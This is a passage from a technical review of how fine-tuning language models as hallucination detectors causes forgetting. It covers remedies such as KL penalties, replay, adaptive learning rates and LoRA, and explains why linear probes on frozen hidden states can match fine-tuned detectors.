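The closest counter-evidence concerns judges, which are models that compare two answers to a question and pick the better one. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B scored 82.4% on MMLU after being trained as a judge, compared with 83.1% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the developer's own general-purpose version. The judge averaged 83.4 over seven general tests and the Instruct model averaged 83.1. The paper concludes that learning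 to judge improves general ability.

That comparison can't really show whether the judge forgot anything. Yu and colleagues trained their judge from the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and compared it with a different model trained from the same base. They don't report the base model's own scores. About a fifth of their training data was ordinary conversation, included to prevent forgetting, and the judging examples contained step-by-step reasoning. Their result shows that a model can be a good judge and still have broad knowledge, but it provides little evidence about the effect of training on one-word verdicts alone.

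### New facts interfere with old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". Before training, they sorted the questions by how well the model could already answer them. A fact was "highly known" if the model's preferred answer was right under all ten prompts, and "unknown" if the model never produced the right answer, even when sampled repeatedly.

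They then trained separate models on each kind of fact and tested them on facts that were not in the training data. The model trained for 50 passes on unknown facts scored 55.8% on highly known facts. Stopping much earlier, when accuracy on validation questions peaked, gave 95.6%. The model trained for 50 passes on highly known facts scored 98.4%, so training for a long time was not harmful in itself.

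With mixed training data, a simple formula predicted test accuracy quite well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Its score should fall to about 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too. The same pattern held for seven types of fact that were missing from the training data, though the effects were less than half as large. Models learn unknown facts slowly, so most of the harm comes late in training. The risk is therefore greater for a team that makes many passes through a small dataset than for one that makes two or three passes through a large one.

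*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the question format during the first pass or two, and its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%. As it memorised the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78%. When the model was trained only on known facts, it ended at 96%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fell to about 85%, compared with 95% to 97% after training only on known facts.

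To test why this happens, they also taught the model which countries some invented places are in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Its accuracy on real places dropped by 10.3 points after it learned 10,000 realistic names, compared with 2.1 points after 10,000 identifiers. Two mixtures of the styles caused drops of 3.8 and 7.2 points, and the larger drop came from the mixture for which the model's hidden states were closer to those for real cities. With a million new facts, the drops were 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for identifiers.

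Kaplan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference between similar items. If the model had run out of room instead, a million identifiers should have done about as much harm as a million names. The interference works much like the two-weight example. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between the two names' hidden states. A fact the model recalls by a wide margin can withstand more interference than one it barely recalls.

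### What a detector's loss covers

None of these experiments trained a detector, so we can only infer how their results apply to detectors. Any damage to general knowledge probably depends a lot on which tokens count towards the loss.

If the model is trained to predict only the verdict, each example teaches it very little about the world. The label "False" on the claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature gives the model one bit of information, without revealing that Jon Fosse won. The results on new and known facts suggest that such training may be fairly safe.

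However, the LoRA probe in the table above also learned only from labels, and its model lost 7.5 points on MMLU. Either new facts are not the only cause of the damage, or labelling many thousands of names and dates interferes with stored facts more than the small amount of information in the labels suggests. The comparison with training on known facts may also underestimate the damage from training a detector, because training on known facts gives the model practice at recalling facts, which is the ability the test measures, and training on labels does not.

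Even with this practice, accuracy fell on "weakly known" facts, which the untrained model never gave as its preferred answer but sometimes produced in sampling. Kaplan and colleagues report that it dropped from about 15–17% to 4–5% when they trained only on highly known facts. They suggest that the training strengthened a way of retrieving facts that works for firmly stored ones but makes faint ones harder to reach. This could matter for closed-book detection, where a model may have only faint knowledge to check a plausible false claim against.

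RATE-FT adds a different risk because it also trains the model on explanations and corrected answers, such as "Jon Fosse". When the model didn't know the correct answer, it is learning the kind of unknown fact that caused forgetting in the experiments above. These facts are also about real people and events, so they should overlap heavily with what the model has stored. RATE-FT's good detection scores don't measure the effect on the rest of the model's knowledge.

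The riskiest choice is probably to compute the training loss on the response being checked as well as on the verdict. Normally, the loss excludes the prompt, which contains that response, and covers only the verdict. If it covers the whole text, the model is trained to write "Haruki Murakami won the prize" as well as to call the sentence false. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) studies a related problem in models that learn from their own answers. It turns false statements from those answers into multiple-choice questions to test whether training has made the model believe them, and reports that models do memorize them. Some of these statements come from the reasoning in answers whose final conclusion was correct, so checking only the conclusion would not remove them.

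### Lost knowledge or lost access

A model that scores lower on a knowledge test after fine-tuning may still have the facts in its weights. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, to output "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to source-based hallucination detection. As the model got better at the task, its accuracy on trivia questions fell sharply. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its attempts to translate English into German were also "True" or "False".

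A model that answers "True" when asked for a person's name is wrong, but it may still know the name. Wang and colleagues call this error format specialisation. They found that it happens early in fine-tuning, because the model learns which words to use before it learns when to use each. They compared the gradient from the real training data with the gradient from the same data with shuffled labels, which leave only the two output words to learn. At the start of training, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. By step 400, the similarity had fallen to around 0.2.

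Wang and colleagues' model kept much more of its other abilities when a separate, removable prompt learned the format first. This supports their view that the format caused much of the loss. A similar loss occurs with images. *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned LLaVA, which reads images and text, on one image-classification dataset at a time. The model then did worse on other datasets, where it ignored the question and gave answers related to its training dataset.

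A detector fine-tuned on label tokens could easily develop the same habit, which is harmless for detection. But the habit can't explain the damage from the LoRA probe, because the probe's training never rewarded the model for writing any particular word.

Weaker reasoning may partly explain the probe's 7.5-point drop on MMLU. Obeso and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering each question. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) found that fine-tuning generally weakens this kind of reasoning, especially in smaller models. Slight changes in each token's probabilities can also add up over a long passage. Some of the drop may therefore come from questions where the model still had the relevant fact but reasoned its way to the wrong option.

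Detector training can also change how willing a model is to commit to an answer. Obeso and colleagues noticed that some models became more cautious when training only lightly penalized changes to their output. When asked about a referee, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong name. The version with adapters also gave a wrong name, but added that it couldn't confirm the answer. These observations are anecdotal and come from probes attached to the last layer, unlike the probe in the MMLU test. Still, a judge that prefers confident and detailed answers could count such caution as a loss of quality.

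Kaplan and colleagues suggest that interference may disrupt recall of facts, too, without erasing them. They cite earlier findings that models often store more knowledge than they can express. Briefly retraining a damaged detector on ordinary questions about unrelated topics could test this. If the detector then recalled facts it had failed to recall before, and the retraining had not mentioned them, the detector training can't have erased them.

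### Whether the damage makes a worse detector

If forgetting harms detection, closed-book detectors should suffer most. Obeso and colleagues found some indirect evidence that a detector's own knowledge matters. When they tested probes for five models on one another's answers, the probes on larger models did better regardless of which model had written the answer. All the probes also did better on answers from smaller models than on answers from larger ones. Their explanation is that a large model may state true facts that a small detector doesn't know and so can't recognise as true. The larger models also had more adapter weights to train, which may explain part of their advantage.

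The direct evidence suggests that a model can lose some general knowledge without becoming a worse detector. The LoRA probe whose model lost 7.5 points on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.894 on LongFact, and a version with a strong penalty, which kept the model's MMLU accuracy, scored almost exactly the same. The probes that transferred well to medical conversations and mathematics had only a weak penalty, and their 8-billion-parameter model also lost some MMLU accuracy. Perhaps noticing that a name is unfamiliar takes less knowledge than recalling the right one. The labels may also have improved the detector enough to hide the harm from forgetting. Hopkins and colleagues similarly suggest that training their lie detectors may have degraded the more general skill that the models had when prompted, but they did not test this.

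Fine-tuned detectors may lose flexibility more readily than knowledge. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on tasks outside their training. Two, JudgeLM and PandaLM, kept to their usual output format even when prompted to explain their reasoning first. A third, Auto-J, scored 58.3% accuracy on HaluEval's question-answering examples with a prompt about factual errors, and 59.6% with its original, general prompt. GPT-4 scored 72.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions and had become classifiers for one task.

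That conclusion is plausible, and it fits what Wang and colleagues found about formats. But Huang and colleagues compared the judges mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much stronger models. Without results for the same open models before fine-tuning, it is hard to know how much of the gap fine-tuning caused. If fine-tuning does remove ability, a team couldn't improve such a detector later by adding a definition or a request for reasoning to the prompt, and would have to retrain it.

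Medical models offer another indirect test because they are already fine-tuned on a narrow subject. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) prompted general and medical models to detect false answers to medical questions. The general average below excludes GPT-4o, which is much larger than the other models.

| F1 | No source text | With source text |
|---|---|---|
| General models, average of nine | 0.533 | 0.784 |
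| Medical models, average of four | 0.522 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 0.619 | 0.773 |

The general models' higher average score is weak evidence that medical training damaged the medical models. Lost knowledge should do the most harm when there is no source, but the gap is tiny in that case and much larger with a source. The averages also compare models of different sizes and families, and two medical models account for the whole gap with a source. OpenBioLLM scored 0.424 and BioMistral 0.648, while the other two medical models average 0.785, the same as the general models.

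The two Llama-3.1-8B models are a fairer comparison because they share a base model. Without a source, the medical one has the higher F1, but mainly because it flags more answers. If half the test answers were hallucinated, the F1 and precision figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 64% for both models. With a source, the same calculation gives 79% for the general model and 74% for the medical one. Medical training may have added enough medical knowledge to make up for anything the model forgot, while making it somewhat worse at reading a source or following the prompt. None of these medical models was trained on hallucination labels, so a detector trained on them might behave differently.

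## How can a detector be trained without that damage?

The surest way to protect a generator is to keep the detector's trained weights out of it, either by using a separate model or by using an adapter that is switched on only for checking. If the same weights must both generate text and detect hallucinations, the best-supported remedy is to penalize changes to the model's output during training. In one test, this preserved the model's general knowledge and lowered the detector's AUROC by only 0.004. Other remedies include mixing in general training data, adjusting the learning rate and using low-rank adapters, but most of the evidence for them comes from models trained on other tasks.

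### Where to put the detector

| Arrangement | Effect on the generator | Extra computation | When the score arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights writes and detects | Changes everything it writes | Almost none | With each token |
| Adapter switched on only for checking | None | Rereads the whole text, unless it can reuse the generator's work | After the response |
| Separate detector model | None | A second model in memory, which reads the whole text | After the response, or slightly behind the generator |
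| Probe on frozen weights | None | Almost none | With each token |

Only the first arrangement puts the generator's abilities at risk. It lets a program act on the score while the model is still writing. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, replacing an answer with an abstention such as "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. But it attempted only 19.1% of all questions instead of 76.1%, so it gave fewer than half as many right answers. A probe on frozen weights can also stop an answer halfway, without any risk to the generator, so the only reason to leave adapters on is their better detection, a gain of about 0.04 AUROC on LongFact.

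Training the generator along with the detector can also reduce hallucination. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained LoRA adapters and a small detection network together, adding the detection loss to the ordinary next-token loss with equal weight. They tested the models on questions with supplied documents, half of which did not contain the answer. Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate fell from 57.0% to 13.3%, partly because it declined 45% of the questions instead of 23%. Its answers were still well formed 98.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. However, Ridder and colleagues ran no benchmarks unrelated to hallucination, so we don't know whether the model kept its general knowledge. Sharing the weights made detection only slightly worse. Qwen3-4B's token-level AUROC was 0.927 after joint training and 0.931 after training for detection alone.

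Switching an ordinary LoRA adapter on and off protects the generator but requires extra computation. As a model processes a text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token, so it can use them when processing later tokens without recomputing them. The adapter changes the weights that produce these numbers, so the detector can't use the stored ones and has to process the whole conversation again.

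*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by applying the adapter only to the tokens after its activation, which are a short instruction and the verdict. The earlier tokens keep the original model's keys and values. Across seven models with up to 14 billion parameters, checking was 2 to 7 times as fast as with ordinary LoRA on 250-token prompts, and over 20 times as fast for most models on the longest prompts. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a version in which the generator can also reuse the adapter's work, for example after the adapter has checked a prompt.

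Activated adapters were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Over seven tasks and four models, ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 points higher on average, which could easily be chance. In the test closest to closed-book detection, the adapter rated the certainty of the base model's answer from 0 to 9. The activated version missed the target rating by 0.49 on average and the ordinary version by 0.50. But the targets were another method's confidence estimates, so the test doesn't directly measure how well either adapter recognises a false answer.

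An activated adapter can't change the hidden states of the response it is checking, because the original weights produced them. It can only learn to use those states better when it gives its verdict. A LoRA probe can change the hidden state at a doubtful name or date, which may be why it did so much better on long answers than a model fine-tuned to give a yes/no verdict. Activated LoRA could have the same weakness as that model, but none of these studies tested it on long answers.

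A switched adapter doesn't protect the detector's own knowledge, because the detector runs on the changed weights. A separate fine-tuned model has the same problem. The training remedies below may therefore help a closed-book detector even when the generator is unaffected.

### Penalising changes to the output

Obeso and colleagues add a penalty to the probe's loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}$$

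The KL term compares the next-token probabilities of the model with and without its adapters. At each position it is

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_0(v)}$$

where $\pi_0(v)$ is the original model's probability for token $v$ and $\pi_\theta(v)$ is the adapted model's. The training program averages this over the text. The result is zero if the adapters change nothing, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty needs no labels and none of the model's original training data, because the frozen model supplies the target.

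The two goals conflict less than they seem to, because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and the adapters can probably record doubt about a name in combinations of them that hardly affect the next token. Without the penalty, nothing steers training towards those combinations. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including those for a second kind of penalty based on ordinary language-modelling loss.

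| Training | KL from original | Win rate against original | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA probe, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |
| Language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
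| Language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |

With a KL penalty of λ = 0.5, the model did at least as well as the original on both general tests, and the LoRA probe kept about nine-tenths of its lead over the linear probe. The model's 52.8% win rate against the original probably doesn't mean that training improved it. A nearly unchanged model should score about 50%, but when Obeso and colleagues raised λ to 0.9999, which gives the probe almost no weight in the loss, the win rate was 46.3%. Differences of three or four points between training runs may be noise, even though the reported 90% intervals extend only about two points either side.

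The language-modelling penalty is the usual next-token loss, $-\ln P$ of the next token in the training text. The original model does not minimise this loss. Suppose it gives the next token a probability of 0.6. The KL penalty is zero if the probability stays at 0.6, while the language-modelling loss keeps falling as the probability rises towards 1. A stronger language-modelling penalty can therefore push the model to memorise the training text. Obeso and colleagues found that raising λ did not consistently reduce the KL divergence and sometimes increased it through overfitting.

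Their training text may have made this worse. They chose prompts that would produce many hallucinations, and other models wrote roughly 15,000 of the 25,000 responses in the main training set. A model that learns to predict this text moves towards other models' tendencies and errors. It may also pick up some of the larger models' knowledge, which could explain why the λ = 0.5 version had the highest MMLU score in the table.

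Work on other tasks also supports penalising KL divergence directly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image classifier and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science and tool use. A curve based only on KL divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting for the classifier and 71% for the language model. When they chose the classifier's training labels to minimise the divergence, it forgot less than with any other method they tried.

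Later tests found a weaker connection between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger divergence often went with less forgetting on one biomedical dataset, though each correlation came from only six models. In the table above, too, the stronger language-modelling penalty produced a slightly larger divergence than the weaker one but a much better MMLU score. A small divergence is a good sign, but it can't replace a test of the model's general knowledge.

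For a detector that writes "True" or "False", the penalty should leave out the verdict token, because training is meant to change that token's probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues apply their penalty to the answer being judged. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities with the average of the two, because KL in either direction gave worse results. The average gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy fell from 29.9 to 10.8 percentage points. This improves the detector but doesn't show how much general knowledge the model kept.

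Trying several values of λ costs little compared with collecting labels. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for the 8-billion-parameter model in under two hours on one H100 GPU, while labelling cost about $0.70 per response.

### Replaying general data

Replay mixes general examples into the detector's training data, so that training also rewards the model for keeping its other abilities. Developers rarely publish the data they used to teach a model to follow instructions, so Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, had the model generate a substitute. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued with a plausible request. They collected 100,000 requests this way, had three models answer each one, and kept the answers those models rated highest.

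Fine-tuning Llama on a mixture of 83% general examples and 17% medical questions raised its average score on four general tests from 39.0 to 39.2. Replacing the general examples with one of eight public datasets gave averages between 35.9 and 38.8. A version of the general examples that took far fewer resources to make, with one unfiltered answer per request from Llama itself, also gave 38.8.

The comparison does not include a model trained only on the medical questions, so it is unclear how much forgetting replay prevented. Ding and Wang made only one pass through the data at a very low learning rate, which might have done little harm even without replay. At their ratio, a team with 2,000 labelled claims would need nearly 10,000 general examples. Yu and colleagues' judge also did well on general tests with a much smaller share of general data, about a fifth.

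The model's own answers seem the best material to replay when training a detector, since the aim is to keep the model as it was. With enough of them, replay pulls the model back towards its original probabilities, much as a KL penalty does. But each replayed token is only one sample from those probabilities, while the KL penalty uses the probability of every possible next token. The penalty is therefore probably more efficient if the original weights are available.

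### Adjusting the learning rate

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, but it can also stop the model from learning the new task. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a schedule called FINCH that takes smaller steps when the training loss is high. They prove that, for small steps, the harm from one step is at most roughly proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the current loss. FINCH keeps this product about constant:

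$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}}}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is a running average of recent losses, and a cap stops the learning rate from growing too large. A loss of 4 halves the base rate, and a loss of 0.25 doubles it.

In one experiment, Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. To test whether the model could still recognise hallucinations, they showed it a right and a wrong answer from HaluEval and asked which was hallucinated. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

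| Training | Accuracy on the new facts | MMLU | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −19.6 | −9.8 |
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 65.8% | −3.2 | not given |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.2 | −4.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −0.8 | +3.3 |

The HaluEval results show that fine-tuning a model on something other than hallucination detection can weaken its ability to recognise hallucinations. FINCH avoided this while letting the model learn almost as much. With Llama-3-8B, it reduced the average drop on four general tests from 9.0 to 1.2 points.

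These models learned new facts, though, and a detector's training loss behaves differently. It starts at only 0.69 if the detector guesses between two labels, and approaches zero if the detector memorises the training labels. FINCH would then raise the learning rate just as memorisation set in, which may be the wrong time. FINCH seems better suited to methods such as RATE-FT, which also teach the model explanations and corrected answers.

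### How much LoRA helps

Much of the case for using LoRA to protect against forgetting comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, then tested it on common-sense and science questions. After training on programming, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414, while a LoRA model of rank 64 averaged 0.509. But the rank-64 model also learned less, solving 42% of the programming test problems after four passes over the training data, compared with a best result of 50% for full fine-tuning. Higher-rank models generally learned more and forgot more. In mathematics, a rank-256 model forgot nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned one.

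Later results are mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new data equally well, but could forget more at high learning rates. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an encoder on several classification tasks in turn. Forgetting averaged 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but LoRA's final accuracy was lower (59.5% compared with 64.5%). In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model learned 168 new MMLU answers with each method, but forgot 188 others with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA.

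An adapter's rank is also only an upper limit on the number of directions its changes can use. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that adapters with a rank of 896 spread their changes over the equivalent of about 361 directions. The most restricted adapters they tested forgot little mainly because they learned little. A penalty that made ordinary adapters use more directions reduced forgetting, usually without reducing learning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) instead penalises changes to the adapter weights, using general data to estimate which changes matter most. It reports about 4 points less forgetting than ordinary LoRA.

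A detector outputs a verdict, which is much simpler than a computer program, so a low rank may be enough. None of these studies tested how a detector's rank affects what the model forgets. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B as a detector lowered its MMLU score by 7.5 points even with LoRA, so adapters alone are not a reliable safeguard.

Stopping training early may help too. Biderman and colleagues found that forgetting tends to grow with training time, and Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors made most of their gains within 400 examples. But early stopping may not keep a model from answering every question with "True" or "False", which Wang and colleagues saw within 300 training steps.

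### Measuring the damage

A team can check for damage by giving the model the same general-knowledge test, with the same prompts, before and after training. It should test the weights as it will use them, so if the adapters stay on while the model writes, they should be on for the test. If they are on only while the model checks for hallucinations, testing with them on measures the general knowledge the detector has lost.

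On the full MMLU, with its standard error of about 0.4 points, a 0.3-point gain means nothing. With only 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of a single score is 1.4 points. As with two detectors, a paired comparison gives a more precise estimate of the change. If training turns $b$ right answers wrong and $c$ wrong answers right, out of $n$ questions, then

$$\text{change} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

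Suppose that 60 of 1,000 answers become wrong and 40 become right. Accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point, so a larger test would be worthwhile. Someone should also read a sample of the answers to check that the model still gives them in the right format.

A multiple-choice test can miss damage to the model's writing. With the weakest KL penalty, Llama-3.1-8B recovered more than half of its lost MMLU accuracy, but its win rate was still only 32.5%. The check should therefore include free-form answers to ordinary requests, compared by a person or a model with no indication of which version wrote each answer. Comparing two sets of answers from the original model in the same way would show how far the win rate can differ from 50% by chance.

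## Why can a small probe on a frozen model match or beat fine-tuning?

A small probe can compete with fine-tuning because a language model's hidden states already contain much of the information a detector needs, and a few hundred labels can be enough to find it. Probes have clearly beaten fine-tuned models at judging long answers, but those fine-tuned models had to give a yes/no verdict after the answer was complete. In the same experiments, probes did even better when training also adjusted the layers below them, even with only 2,000 labelled responses. So the advantage seems to come mostly from scoring the hidden states directly, and less from leaving the model frozen.

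### What the activations already contain

When a model generates someone's year of birth, its hidden state may reflect how much it has learned about that person. Obeso and colleagues cite interpretability research that found directions in hidden states corresponding to whether a model has information about an entity. These directions also influence whether the model answers a question or declines, so the model itself seems to use this information. Each direction defines a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, which is what a linear probe computes.

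The output probabilities contain only part of this information. On LongFact, scoring names and dates by how improbable their tokens were gave an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B, while a linear probe on the same frozen model reached 0.854. On short trivia answers, however, the spread of the next-token probabilities gave 0.938 with no training, compared with 0.918 for the linear probe.

The probes don't seem to detect errors mainly by recognising which types of item are often wrong. Obeso and colleagues sorted the items by type (dates, people, organisations and so on) and found that the probes did about equally well within each type. A probe that recognised only the type would do no better than chance on that test. The probes could still be relying on something that varies within a type, such as how obscure the topic is.

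Information about whether an answer is true is not always easy to find in a model's hidden states. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, argue that pretraining rewards fluent text, so hidden states often fail to separate true answers from false ones. They classified Llama-3.1-8B's answers by whether the final hidden state was closer to the average for truthful answers or the average for hallucinated ones. On TruthfulQA this gave an AUROC of 0.522, about the same as guessing, while a small network trained on the model's frozen states reached 0.782. Hidden states probably differ mostly in topic and wording, and these differences are much larger than the difference between the two averages, but a trained probe can learn to ignore them.

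### Four thousand parameters or 42 million

A linear probe on a hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 parameters, one weight for each of the state's 4,096 numbers plus a constant. A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ on a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns has $r(d+k)$ parameters. The table lists the parameter counts for rank-16 adapters on every linear layer in one of the model's 32 blocks.

| Matrices | Size of each | Adapter parameters |
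|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Key and value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 163,840 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 4,096 × 14,336 | 884,736 |
| Total for one block | | 1,310,720 |

The adapters have about 42 million parameters across 32 blocks, roughly 10,000 times as many as the probe. With 500 labels, that is about 84,000 parameters per label, compared with about 8 for the probe.

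Like the adapters, the probe has more parameters than there are labels, so it can overfit too. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate up to 4,097 points whatever their labels are, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. A probe could therefore fit all 500 labels even if they were assigned at random.

What protects a probe is a limit on its weights. The usual method adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the squared length of $\mathbf{w}$, so the probe can't rely on large weights to fit a few odd examples. For a linear classifier whose weight vector has length at most $B$, on hidden states of length at most $R$, a standard result bounds the typical gap between training and test loss by a constant times

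$$\frac{BR}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. The number of dimensions does not appear. A probe that separates the classes with small weights can therefore generalise from few labels, while one that needs large weights may not.

A probe can fit an odd example only by tilting $\mathbf{w}$, which also changes its score for every other example. Adapters can also move the odd example's hidden state, perhaps by responding to a rare phrase in it. A low learning rate and early stopping limit this, so training 84,000 parameters per label doesn't necessarily cause severe overfitting.

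Another practical advantage of probes is that logistic regression with the penalty has a single best solution, so the random seed doesn't matter and only the choice of examples can change the result. Once the hidden states are stored, training takes little computation, so it is easy to repeat on many random subsets of the labels. The main danger is trying all 32 layers and reporting the best score from a small validation set. Some of that score will be luck, so the final figure should come from examples that weren't used to choose the layer.

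### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

Fine-tuning can also do harm when there are plenty of labels. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared linear probes with full fine-tuning on image classifiers. They attribute the harm to the way fine-tuning changes the features (the numbers that the final layer receives) for inputs like the training data, but leaves them largely unchanged for other inputs. The final layer adapts to the changed features, so it is wrong for those other inputs.

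A tiny model shows how this works. It turns two inputs into one feature, $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and outputs $v h$. Pretraining has set both $b_1$ and $b_2$ to 1. The right output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, so the feature is already ideal and the model only needs $v = 2$. Every training input is (1, 0), for which the right output is 2.

A probe keeps $b_1$ and $b_2$ fixed and learns $v = 2$, so it also gives the correct output, 2, for a new kind of input, (0, 1). Fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and trains all three parameters at once. With very small steps, it ends at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$, which leaves no training error because $1.25 \times 1.60 = 2$. But $x_2$ was zero in every training example, so $b_2$ is still 1 and the output for (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2.

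The remedy is to train the probe first and fine-tune afterwards. In this example, fine-tuning would start from $v = 2$, where the training error is already zero, so it would change nothing. Real features are imperfect, so fine-tuning can still improve them, but it no longer has to distort them to make up for a bad final layer.

Kumar and colleagues tested this by training models on six image datasets and evaluating them on ten out-of-distribution test sets. For example, they trained one model to recognise bears using images of black bears and sloth bears, then tested it on brown bears and polar bears. The table shows average accuracy.

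| Training | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Probe first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear probe did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets. Fine-tuning did better on the other two, which closely resembled the training data. Early stopping did not fix the problem, even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data itself to choose the learning rate and stopping point. Fine-tuning then averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%. Training the probe before fine-tuning made the features move much less. On the dataset with the bears, they moved about a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning.

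The training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to over a million, so this is not really evidence about small datasets. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier image study in which probes could beat fine-tuning even in-distribution when there were very few examples. But fine-tuning did better on all 11 of that study's datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class. A team with 250 hallucinated and 250 grounded responses has far more than 30 per class, although the image datasets had more examples in total because they had many classes.

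Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the idea to text and to LoRA, using the RoBERTa-base encoder. One of their datasets, RTE, tests whether a model can tell if one text follows from another, which is close to source-based hallucination detection. On RTE, LoRA moved the features by an average distance of 10.6, compared with 4.6 when they trained the probe first. They report that training the probe before full fine-tuning also improved accuracy, in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

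They found a second reason why the features move less. Training a probe makes its weights grow, by about 40 times on RTE. With larger weights, a small change in the features has a large effect on the output, so fine-tuning needs to change them less. The larger weights also make the model overconfident. On RTE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 18.1 percentage points for LoRA with the probe trained first and 11.9 for LoRA alone. Dividing the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities reduced the gaps to 5.7 and 6.2 points. The constant can be chosen using a small validation set, and dividing by it doesn't affect AUROC.

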